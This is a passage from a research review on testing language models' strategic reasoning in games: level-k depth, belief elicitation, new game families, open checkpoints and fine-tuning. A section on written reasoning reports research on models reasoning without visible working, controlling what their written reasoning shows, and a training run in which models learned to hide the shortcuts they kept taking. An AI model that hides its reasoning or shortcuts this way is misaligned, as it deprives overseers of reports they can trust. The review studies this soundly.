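The calculation also assumes that difficulty lowers both players' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one of them starts near 100 per cent. Odds are a reasonable alternative scale. The control's odds of solving a game fall from 4 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, a factor of 1.7. The same factor would lower the closed model's score from 95 to 92 per cent, which leaves 32 points unexplained instead of 25. Both scales leave an unexplained drop, and the result would be unreliable if its sign depended on the scale.

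Everything else has to stay the same, including the answer format, the reasoning allowance and the version of the model. If only the closed model has trouble with the format of the new games, its errors will be mistaken for an effect of lost familiarity. The number of games also matters. With 200 different games in each of the four cells, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 14 to 36 points. But there are far fewer than 200 famous games, and running one of them 200 times measures performance only on that game.

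If all the assumptions hold, the 25 points are the part of the score due to familiarity. That familiarity could have come from either pretraining text or practice during reinforcement learning. The remaining 60 per cent did not necessarily come from reasoning, since a simple rule may solve many of the new games.

### Drawing games from a large family

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton argue that nobody can assemble a set of games that a model has certainly never seen, even for models with public weights, "never mind private models". They propose defining a large family of games in advance and sampling from it at random. They varied the rules of the 11–20 game, such as the range of requests and the size and nature of the bonus, to produce 883,320 games. Some are cooperative, some are zero-sum, and many have a dominant strategy. They drew 1,500 of these games and had 4,500 people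 each play one.

To predict people's choices, they gave GPT-4o written instructions to reason to various depths. They had fitted the mixture of depths to the choices of Arad and Rubinstein's students months before the new games existed. On average, these agents gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the instructions, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did. Instructions to pick particular numbers could also match the human results in one version of the original game, but they failed in other versions, much as a memorised answer would.

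Because the 1,500 games are a random sample, the averages hold for the whole family of games within the stated uncertainty, even if a few of the games were in GPT-4o's training data. This supports a claim about how well the agents predict people's play in these games. It is less useful for measuring reasoning, because every game in the family is derived from the 11–20 game, and a rule learned from that game might work in many of the others.

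*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far of current models on new games. Its generator produces card games with betting, varying the deck, the hands, the order of betting, the auctions, the hidden roles and the conditions that trigger extra rounds. In one game, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight, can pay to peek at an opponent's card, and loses three points at the end for each King they hold. The researchers generated 12,351 games, kept 2,000 after checking that they were playable and fair, and chose 50 that differed as much as possible. Twelve models played 40,412 matches between April and September 2026.

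The researchers measured each model's strength as its average advantage in chips per game. GPT-6 Astra came first with 0.72, but its confidence interval overlaps those of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 0.45 each, and Llama 3.3 70B was far behind at −2.56.

The ranking predicted play in games that were new to every model. Shadarevian and colleagues fixed their predictions in advance for ten new games from the same generator, and the rank correlation with the results was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. For ten generated card games without betting, it was 0.83. They also built six games of very different kinds, including a board game, a market and a contract negotiation. The correlation was between 0.66 and 0.88 for each of these games and 0.95 for all six combined. General ability does not account for this agreement.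 The correlation with the six games was still 0.90 after controlling for each model's score on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers. With only ten models, the interval for that figure is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00.

These results rule out memorised solutions as the main source of the ranking, but the ranking does not measure how deeply the models reason. The strongest models gained most in games where a good move depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds, and written reasoning about the opponent was not associated with winning more. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exactly how a programmed opponent would play, both models earned about as much as a best response could. Without that information, their earnings were only 81 and 71 per cent of the way, respectively, from those of the worst possible response to those of the best.

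One small game shows that a skilled player can still do badly against a particular opponent. GPT-6 Astra worked out the equilibrium, in which a player with a weak card sometimes bluffs, and it bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B. Llama called every time, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff. Astra could not have known which opponent it faced, but it scored −0.95 in that game, for the same reason that a guess of 0 would have lost to Nagel's subjects.

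### When a new game resembles a known one

Someone who doubts that a model reasons can always object that a new game is a known game in disguise. Shadarevian and colleagues tested one version of this objection by measuring how far each of their games was from Kuhn and Leduc poker, two small games common in research. If models won by recognising poker, the strong models should have had their largest lead in the games most like it. Their lead instead grew with distance, and distance made almost no difference once the researchers controlled for the games' complexity. The strong models could still have drawn on general knowledge of card games. The researchers accept this and count such knowledge as part of what they want to measure. A company could also train a model on thousands of games from the same generator. Fresh games would still guard against stored solutions, but the model would have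 had practice that its competitors lacked.

The objection is more serious for small games. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 144 distinct two-by-two games without ties, treating games that differ only in the names of the actions as the same. In 72 of them, the first player has a dominant action and doesn't need to predict what the other player will do. In another 36, only the other player has a dominant action, so the first player has to anticipate it. The remaining 36 have either two pure-strategy equilibria or none. A player who always takes the action with the best worst outcome, without considering the opponent, is right in all of the first 72 games and half of the next 36, which is 83 per cent of the games that can be solved by eliminating dominated actions. A model could score that well on randomly drawn new games of this kind without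 any strategic reasoning.

Researchers therefore need to choose new games in which such rules fail. One way is to change only the other player's payoffs:

| | Other plays left | Other plays right |
|---|---|---|
| You play top | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| You play bottom | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |

Suppose you choose top or bottom and the other player chooses left or right, and your best reply is top to left and bottom to right. The other player gets more from left whatever you do, so you do best by choosing top. If the other player's two payoffs in each row are swapped, they get 3 from left and 4 from right when you choose top, and 2 and 3 when you choose bottom. They now prefer right, so your best reply is bottom, even though your own payoffs haven't changed. A model that considers only its own payoffs, or follows a fixed habit, will give the same answer both times, and only one that takes the other player's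 incentives into account will switch correctly. Two-by-two games that elimination can solve never require more than this one step of anticipation, so testing deeper reasoning requires more actions or more players.

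## Measuring beliefs, choices and written reasoning separately

A new game can show that a model takes its opponent's incentives into account, but how many steps it reasons through still depends on whom it thinks it is playing. In the 11–20 game, even a player who can reason through ten steps should ask for 19 if they expect the other player to ask for 20, and the usual count would credit them with one step. A move depends on what the player believes about the opponent, whether they can work out the best reply to that belief, and what they want. A move that looks shallow can come from any of these, so researchers have to measure them separately.

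### Fixing or eliciting the belief

A researcher can fix a model's belief by telling it what the opponent will do, or elicit the belief by asking for a prediction. Either way, the belief is a set of probabilities, μ, over the opponent's possible actions. The researcher calculates the expected payoff *U*(*a*, μ) of every action *a* and compares the best of them with the action *c* that the model chose:

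regret = max_a *U*(*a*, μ) − *U*(*c*, μ)

A regret of zero means that the model best-responded to its belief, even if the belief was wrong. Suppose a model predicts a 60 per cent chance that the other player will ask for 18 and a 40 per cent chance that they will ask for 20. Asking for 17 then earns 17 + 20 × 0.6 = 29 shekels on average, and asking for 19 earns 19 + 20 × 0.4 = 27, so asking for 19 has a regret of 2.

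This calculation assumes that the model wants only its own payoff. If it knows that the other player will ask for 16, a selfish model asks for 15, which gives it 35 and the other player 16. By asking for 17 it would get only 17, but the other player would collect the bonus and get 36. A player who gives the other's payoff more than 0.9 times the weight of its own prefers that outcome. Combining free play, a prediction and a fixed belief can therefore separate explanations that look alike in free play, as in these invented examples:

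| Request in free play | Prediction of the other's request | Request when told the other asks for 16 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20 | 15 | Replies well and expects a shallow opponent |
| 19 | 17 | 15 | Can reply when told, but does not act on its own prediction |
| 18 | 17 | 17 | Wants the other player to have the bonus, or has misread the rule |
| 19 | 17 | 19 | Gives a fixed answer |

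In the third row, the researcher can rule out a misreading by asking the model to calculate a few payoffs. Gao and colleagues found this misreading in the Claude 3 models.

Asking a model what it believes can also change the belief. A request to predict the opponent's move is a hint to think about the opponent, and the model's next move may reflect deeper reasoning than it otherwise would. Asking for the prediction in a separate session avoids the hint, but the prediction and the move then come from different runs, so the researcher has to repeat both many times and compare the two sets of answers.

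### Eight models and a described opponent

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, measured beliefs separately from choices in eight models, including o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking. Newer models have since replaced them. The models played the beauty contest, the 11–20 game and a payoff table that gave each player six actions named only by letters. The researchers added the table because the other two games are widely known.

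They began by telling each model how deeply its opponent reasoned and checking whether it gave the matching reply. Most models could do this at fairly deep levels, and the reasoning models did it better. In the beauty contest, many errors came from arithmetic. A model had to multiply by the same fraction repeatedly and come within 5 per cent of the right number. Widening the margin to 10 per cent often raised the scores considerably.

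The unlabelled table distinguishes some depths of reasoning better than others. If the level-0 player picks at random, the row player chooses C, B, D, E, F and A at levels 1 to 6. The choices then alternate between F and A, so a level-7 player chooses the same row as a level-5 player. Both players get the same payoff in every cell, and the largest payoff, 96, is in row A. A model that picked the row with the largest number would therefore pass as a level-6 player, although it would fail when prompted to reason at most other levels.

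The researchers then let the models play the beauty contest without a stated level. In another test, they varied the description of the opponent. The table shows the most common level, with ∞ for choosing the equilibrium directly.

| Model | Free play, 100 runs | Opponent test, baseline | Human | Language model | Expert | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | ∞ | ∞ |
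| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | ∞ | ∞ |
| o3-mini | 9 | ∞ | 2 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | ∞ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | ∞ | 4 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4 | 3 | 3 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1 | ∞ | 2 | ∞ | 5 | ∞ |

In free play, six of the eight models usually stopped at level 3 or 4, though most of them could go much deeper when told to. The models' written steps also suggest that they can reason further than their answers show. In 37 per cent of its runs with thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked through more steps than its final number needed and then went back to a shallower one. The exact stopping point is less certain, because three of the eight models went straight to the equilibrium in the baseline of the opponent test.

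The opponent's identity had a much clearer effect. o3 stopped at level 2 against a human and named the equilibrium against another language model, an expert or itself. A researcher who scored only its guesses against humans would have measured its beliefs about how humans play. Those beliefs may well come from published results, and the model may also have memorised the advice to name 0 against an expert.

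A best-response test provides little evidence of strategic reasoning when several actions are equally good. In the 11–20 game, the models mostly repeated one or two requests instead of spreading their choices as the equilibrium requires, and raising the sampling temperature from 0.25 to 0.75 made little difference. But if a player expects the opponent to follow the equilibrium, every request from 15 to 20 has zero regret, so a model could pick any of them by habit and still pass the test.

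Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli conclude that strategic reasoning can emerge "from language modeling objectives alone". Their experiment cannot support this, because companies had trained all eight of the tested models further after pretraining.

### A different action for each depth

The repetition in the unlabelled table is an example of a general problem. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, turn it into a rule for choosing games. Let *a*^(0) be the level-0 action and *a*^(*k*) the best reply to *a*^(*k*−1). A game can distinguish depths up to *K* only if

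*a*^(*j*) ≠ *a*^(*k*) for all 0 ≤ *j* < *k* ≤ *K*

They apply the rule to a simplified version of a negotiation game from *K-Level Reasoning*, in which two players divide a pool of items. Each player demands some of the items and gets them if the two demands are compatible. Suppose there are five books and a level-0 player demands three. The best reply is to demand the other two, and the best reply to a demand for two is to demand three. Levels 0 and 2 therefore make the same demand, as do levels 1 and 3, so repeating the game cannot distinguish level 0 from level 2 or level 1 from level 3.

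The two-thirds beauty contest satisfies the rule when players can name exact numbers, but if they must name whole numbers, levels 9 and 10 both round to 1. The original 11–20 game distinguishes levels 0 to 9, but a model that has worked out the step from 20 to 19 can keep subtracting one without considering how anyone would reply.

Zhang and Sarkar designed Ring 11–20 to detect this shortcut. Five players sit in a ring and each asks for a whole number from 1 to 20. Each player receives the number they ask for, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than their left neighbour's number and plus 3 if it is exactly 7 more than their right neighbour's. A level-*k* player expects both neighbours to be at level *k* − 1.

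| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 19 | 16 | 13 |

Each of the first three steps lowers the best request by 3. When both neighbours ask for 11, the best request rises to 18, which earns 18 + 3 = 21. Asking for 20 earns 20, and subtracting 3 again to ask for 8 earns 8 + 10 = 18. A model that continues the pattern asks for 8, which matches no level. At level 10 the sequence returns to 20, so the game cannot measure reasoning deeper than level 9.

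The experiment also used three other games. One was a version of the 11–20 game with new numbers. In the second, an all-pay auction, both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins a prize of 12. In the third, the Nash demand game, each player demands part of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the player who demanded less gets 80 per cent of their demand and the other gets nothing. A model can reach nearly every correct answer in these three games by continuing a pattern, so success in the ring is better evidence that it worked out each reply.

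### Ten depths, stated or inferred

Zhang and Sarkar tested the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three open-weight models. In one condition, the prompt stated the opponent's level, from 0 to 9, so the correct reply was one level deeper. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the level. The table gives the percentage of correct moves with a stated level, then with past moves.

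| Model | 11–20 variant | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When told the opponent's level, the three open models were usually right even at considerable depth, including in the ring. Sonnet was right only about half of the time, though almost always within one level. Its written reasoning shows that it tended to stop one step early beyond a depth of four. In the 11–20 variant, for example, a level-5 opponent asks for 60 and the best reply is 58, but Sonnet would expect 62 and reply with 60. It calculated each best reply correctly but had the wrong belief about the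 opponent. The moves alone would not have distinguished this from a calculation error.

The prompt may also have contributed to Sonnet's errors. Zhang and Sarkar described opponents at levels 0 to 3 in words, such as "a basic strategic thinker", and gave the level as a number from level 4 on. Sonnet's accuracy changed at the same point as the wording, and they acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of wording and depth.

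Zhang and Sarkar interpret the low scores with past moves as a failure to infer how the opponent thinks, but a good part of the drop may come from the scoring. The past moves came from a player who usually made the move for its level but sometimes made others, with probabilities set by a logit rule. A model's answer counted as correct only if it was the best reply to the move for that level, which may not be the best reply to the player's mixture of moves.

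At the deepest level of the 11–20 variant, the sampling formula makes the opponent ask for 52 about 76 per cent of the time and for larger amounts in nearly all other cases. Undercutting by two earns a bonus of 24 in this version, so the answer counted as correct, 50, earns an average of 50 + 24 × 0.76, or about 68. Asking for 70 always earns 70. The models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 runs, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back to the level-0 choice, although it was more profitable than 50.

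The same calculation fits the results in the other games. Against a level-1 opponent in the auction, a bid of 2 is counted as correct and earns about 7.4 on average, while a bid of 3 earns about 8.1. If answers one level off also count, accuracy in the auction rises from 10–18 per cent to 78–90 per cent. The gap is larger in the demand game, where the answer counted as correct against a level-1 opponent is 18. That demand earns about 5.9, while a demand of 15 earns about 10.5 but looks three levels too deep. Accuracy there was close to zero. A model that weighed the whole record of past moves would have received very similar scores, though this does not prove that the models did so. Calculating regret against the 30 moves that the model actually saw would settle whether they did.

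### What following a stated level leaves open

A correct reply to a level-7 opponent shows that a model can carry out eight steps when a prompt asks for them, but not that it would take even two in a negotiation where nobody mentions levels. The models in Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's study could usually go deeper than they chose to, so neither a capacity score nor a free-play score would have been an accurate estimate of the other.

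Zhang and Sarkar's prompts gave the models a lot of help. They told every model that it was "a rational game-theory player", and from level 4 on they explained that each level best-responds to the one below, down to a level-0 player whose behaviour they also described. A short program could follow that procedure. A language model that had practised such exercises during reinforcement learning would also pass, in any game where it could compare the payoffs. By the earlier definition of depth, that is a real ability if it works on new games, but it may still depend on having the procedure in the prompt.

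Showing the model its opponent's past moves comes closer to unprompted play, because the model can use or ignore them. But the prompt in this experiment suggested that the data might help the model anticipate the opponent's strategy. A stricter test would leave out that suggestion and include the past moves among other facts about the situation.

### Beliefs that models do not act on

Models that form a good belief by themselves may still fail to use it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tested this with three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In its simplest games, the model saw a payoff table with two actions per player and a record of earlier rounds against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed, hidden probability. The model had to answer with only one letter.

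The researchers measured the model's belief about the opponent by asking for it directly and by training a simple linear predictor, called a probe, to estimate the opponent's probabilities from the model's internal activations. In four of five tasks across several kinds of game, the probe's estimates were more accurate than the model's stated ones. A model may therefore have more information about its opponent than an inaccurate stated belief suggests, and an outsider cannot run a probe on a closed model to check.

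The researchers then calculated the best response to each belief. Playing the best response to the belief read by the probe would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. This figure includes very small gains, which are almost inevitable when a model puts some probability on the worse action, so the size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random choice, and the conclusion held when the researchers counted only each model's most probable action.

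The probe may have found information that the model never uses when it chooses, but that would not explain why the models also underused their stated beliefs. A more important limitation is that the models could not write anything before answering, so the experiment measured quick play. The gap between beliefs and choices may also be shrinking in newer models. For the closed model GPT-5.4 mini, it largely disappeared in two-action games but returned in three-action games.

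A model can play well without stating a correct belief about its opponent. In one test, models had to identify which of two types of opponent they faced. The larger models chose the best response most often in the version where the opponent's type was hardest to recover from either the models' answers or their activations. They may have responded to the pattern of past moves without classifying the opponent. If so, a researcher who treated a model's wrong classification as its belief would wrongly conclude that its choices were inconsistent with its beliefs.

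### How far to trust written reasoning

Written reasoning often seems to provide a belief and a calculation without extra questions. Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extract the expected opponent move from each transcript and support it with an exact quotation, without seeing the final move or the target level. When the opponent's level was stated, the belief and the move nearly always implied the same depth of reasoning. The measured agreement is probably somewhat too high, because confused transcripts often yielded no clear belief and were left out of the comparison. Agreement also doesn't establish that the written steps produced the move, since a model could choose 58 first and then write a chain of replies that ends there.

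They also counted how often a model wrote that its opponent was thinking about the model's own choice. When the models had to infer the level from past moves, all four were more accurate in runs where they made such a remark. Sonnet's accuracy, for example, was 40 per cent with such a remark and 19 per cent without. DeepSeek v4 Pro made these remarks in 66 per cent of its runs. Sonnet made them in only 6 per cent but had the highest overall accuracy in this condition, so the absence of such a remark is poor evidence that a model ignored its opponent.

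Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported on this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on its findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems this way if they would take the student about six minutes or less. Working out ten replies in the 11–20 game is much easier than those 40-minute problems. An instruction to answer with a single number, which Jia and colleagues used to exclude written thinking, therefore no longer ensures that a model answers without reasoning.

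Researchers cannot always test a model with thinking turned off, either. According to Google Cloud's developer documentation, users cannot turn off thinking for Gemini 3 Pro, so an outsider cannot compare that model's play with and without it. If a provider returns only a summary of the thinking, or none of it, researchers also cannot check whether the model considered and rejected a deeper reply.

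Training can change what a model writes as well as what it does. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with better pretraining reason more without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. AISI tested this control by telling models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Because the tests used explicit instructions, they do not show how often models omit things in ordinary use. Still, these findings make it risky to compare two generations of models by the number of steps they write.

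Training can remove evidence of a behaviour from a model's written reasoning without removing the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The run was small and did not produce a released model. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

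A similar penalty could distort evidence about how models reason in games. If raters disliked answers that cite a textbook solution, a model might learn to stop mentioning the solution while still using it. Researchers who searched its explanations for signs of recall would then find fewer, even though the model relied on recall just as much.

Written reasoning is more useful when the researcher changes the facts given to the model and checks whether the reasoning and the move change together. Suppose a model writes that it expects 60 and replies with 58. The researcher can rerun the game with facts that should lead it to expect 64. If the model now writes 64 and replies with 62, its explanation correctly predicted a new choice. If it writes 64 but still replies with 58, the explanation did not describe how it chose.

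## Open checkpoints and fine-tuning as substitutes for missing information

With a closed model, researchers can change the facts in a prompt and see whether the move changes, but they cannot look up what training contributed. The developers of a few fully open models publish the training text and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different points in training. Researchers can then count how often a game appears in the text and compare the model's play before and after each stage of training.

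### Searching the training text for a game

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, presented a tool that traces a language model's output back to trillions of tokens of training text. Most of them work at the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool splits the output into tokens and, starting from each new word, looks for the longest stretch that also occurs word for word in the training data. It then adjusts stretches that would break a word and drops any that lie inside a longer match.

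The search is fast because the tool uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows each position. The tool finds a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the index left to search, much as a person might look up a word in a dictionary. This takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens.

A researcher studying games would search the training data separately for each game's rules, solution and published results. If, among games of similar difficulty, depth scores were higher for those whose solutions appeared more often, recall would be a likely explanation. No one seems to have published such counts, even for the Prisoner's Dilemma or the beauty contest.

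An exact search misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of seven tokens but did far worse on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share. The search could likewise miss a lecture note that changed the 11–20 game's shekels to dollars and its range to 1–10, so a count of zero does not show that the game is absent.

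Searching by meaning is an alternative. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) represents benchmark questions and web documents as vectors and ranks the documents by how close they are to the questions. The ranking was meant to select better pretraining data, but it could also find reworded games. Someone would still have to read the top results, because even the highest-ranked documents had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest question, out of a maximum of 1.

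A game's count in an open corpus is also some evidence of whether closed models were trained on it. Companies train on much of the same public web, so a game with thousands of copies in OLMo's data is very likely in theirs too. Their data may still include a game that is missing from OLMo's, for example from a licensed textbook or a company's own set of training problems.

Finding a game in the training text does not show that the text determines the model's move. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) examined this in four open-weight models by changing the wording of the Prisoner's Dilemma step by step. When the moves were named "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated almost every time, whatever the framing or payoffs. When the names were "Circle" and "Square", all four models played a noisy mixture. The smallest model, with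 8 billion parameters, often played close to the equilibrium, but a different framing could make it cooperate every time. A readout of its internal activity looked the same despite this change. The paper concludes that the small model defected because it recognised the game. Familiar wording had therefore led to underestimates of the larger models' strategic reasoning and an overestimate of the smallest model's.

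### One model at five stages

Models from different families can differ for many reasons, but comparing successive checkpoints of a single model isolates one stage of training at a time. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) follows OLMo 2 1B from the base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR to the released version.

The study measures whether a player repeats a move that has just failed, which is a simpler behaviour than depth of reasoning. The games were Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. For each position, Gumaan recorded the probability that the model gave to a particular bad move. A program then added the move to the transcript with a message that it had failed, showed the same position, and recorded the probability again. In another condition, the message was only "Move received". Comparing the two conditions separates the effect of the failure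 message from the effect of having the move in the transcript.

The table shows the change in the failed move's log probability per token, averaged over three ways of writing the moves. A positive number means the move became more likely.

| Checkpoint | Total change | From the move being in the transcript | From the message that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +0.52 | +0.49 | +0.03 |
| After SFT | +0.42 | +0.28 | +0.14 |
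| After DPO | +0.12 | −0.23 | +0.35 |
| After RLVR | +0.15 | −0.20 | +0.35 |
| Released model | +0.16 | −0.20 | +0.37 |

In the base model, a failed move became about 1.7 times as likely per token (e^0.52) once it appeared in the transcript. Preference training removed most of this effect, and RLVR hardly changed it. The base model's copying is consistent with the suspicion that base models in *CoopShift* kept cooperating because the prompt contained so many of their own earlier moves.

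The last two columns show that after DPO, the model no longer tended to copy the move, but the failure message now made the move more likely than a neutral message did. These two large changes nearly cancel, so a test of the released model's total effect would miss them. A closed model's depth score could also combine large changes in opposite directions.

The study is small, with 20 positions per game for each checkpoint, and Gumaan could not run a planned check on a model with 7 billion parameters. Because the study covers only one lineage, it cannot show whether DPO itself or this particular preference data reduced the copying. The choice of bad moves also matters, since most were made by altering a correct move and the model would rarely have played them. In eight other small models, a failure record made the models' own likely mistakes less probable, although the models still repeated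 many of them.

### From open lineages to a closed model

Suppose researchers repeat such a comparison in several open lineages, this time with a depth score or a cooperation rate. For each lineage they calculate the change Δ at a given stage, which is the score after the stage minus the score before it. If a closed model scores *Y*, a plausible range for its score without that stage runs from

*Y* − largest Δ to *Y* − smallest Δ

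Cooperation rates are easier to handle as odds, because preference training multiplies the odds. Suppose it multiplied the odds of cooperation by between 0.5 and 4 in seven open lineages, and a closed model now cooperates in 80 per cent of games, which is odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by 4 gives even odds, or 50 per cent, and dividing by 0.5 gives 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. If the closed model's preference training had an effect within the same range, the model might have cooperated in anywhere from 50 to 89 per cent of games beforehand.

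Even this range may not contain the right answer. If the closed model's change is a random draw from the same population as the seven others, it falls between the smallest and largest of them with probability (7 − 1)/(7 + 1), or 75 per cent. For *n* lineages the probability is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), so researchers would need 39 lineages to reach 95 per cent. Running more games in each lineage measures each change more precisely but does not remove real differences between lineages.

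The calculation depends on the closed model resembling the open ones in three respects:

- Its training recipe must be similar. A company may add stages, repeat them or reward different things. The effect of a stage also depends on the earlier ones, as in the experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, where reinforcement learning helped much more if the model already knew two methods.
- Its scale must be similar, or the effect must not depend on scale. The wording of the Prisoner's Dilemma affected the 8-billion-parameter model and its larger counterparts differently, and many closed models are probably far larger than any of them.
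- Its data must be similar, both in the pretraining text and in the demonstrations and comparisons. Open developers often reuse each other's data and models, so seven lineages may amount to only three or four independent ones. Many of the model pairs that Shapira and colleagues compared belong to a single family, Qwen.

Researchers can test some of this within the open models by leaving out each lineage in turn, predicting its change from the others, and counting how often the prediction range contains the true value. They can also check whether the change grows or shrinks with model size. If there is a clear trend, the range may not apply to a much larger model.

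Removing the average change from the closed model's score can make the estimate worse. In the invented example, suppose preference training multiplied the odds of cooperation by 1.5 in the average lineage but by 0.8 in the closed model, whose true rate before that training was 83 per cent. The corrected figure would be 73 per cent, further from the truth than the uncorrected 80. A correction requires the closed model's own change, which only the company can measure.

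The range of changes that preference training has produced in open models is more useful for judging explanations of a gap between two closed models. If the gap is smaller than those changes, attributing it to reasoning requires more evidence. If it is much larger than the change in any open lineage, preference training alone is less likely to explain it, although an unusual recipe could still be responsible.

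### Giving every model the same practice

Another approach tries to reduce the effect of unknown past training. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) propose training all models on the same kind of task before comparing them. They note that a developer can raise a benchmark score by training on the test questions themselves, which is cheating or an accident, or by training on the type of task, for example by adding multiple-choice questions to the pretraining text. The second practice is common and legitimate, but it makes comparisons misleading because some models have had more of this training than others.

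The researchers compared 56 base models from 2021 to 2024, split by whether they were trained before or after November 2023, holding pretraining compute fixed. The newer models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K, and compared them again. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

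| Comparison | Gap before | Gap after the same practice |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, ARC with lettered answers | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Older models with and without deliberate practice, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without deliberate practice, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |

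The fourth and fifth rows are a check on the method. The researchers created an advantage by training copies of the older models on the task, then removed it by training all the models further. On ARC, a set of school science questions, newer models had an advantage only when the prompt listed the answers as A, B, C and D, not when the researchers scored the probability of each full answer. Depth scores could also depend on the answer format, since some models may have had far more practice than others at reading payoff tables and replying with a row number.

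The method assumes that practice has diminishing returns. A model that has already practised a lot should gain little from more, while the others catch up. If extra practice kept helping every model equally, the original advantage would remain. The practice must also resemble the test. On MMLU Pro, which has ten possible answers per question, training on questions that mostly had four answers left two-thirds of the gap. When the researchers cut the test to four answers, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

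Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that the choice of practice data strongly affects accuracy on reasoning tasks. A small maths model's accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which collection supplied the 1,000 examples used to fine-tune it. They propose instead using reinforcement learning on the test questions, without the answers. The model first learns the format from one solved example, and training then rewards the answer it gives most often to each question.

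This method almost eliminated an average gap of 27 points between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and versions that others had trained for reasoning. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs kept a lead, which suggests that it had learned more than the format. But Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from memory, so the practice may have brought out stored answers as well as reasoning. Wang and Heckel report that the gap narrowed similarly for Llama models.

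Their training method would be a poor choice for games. If a model cooperates in 60 per cent of its attempts, rewarding the most frequent answer would push it towards cooperating every time, whether or not cooperation was the best response.

### Training a closed model on games

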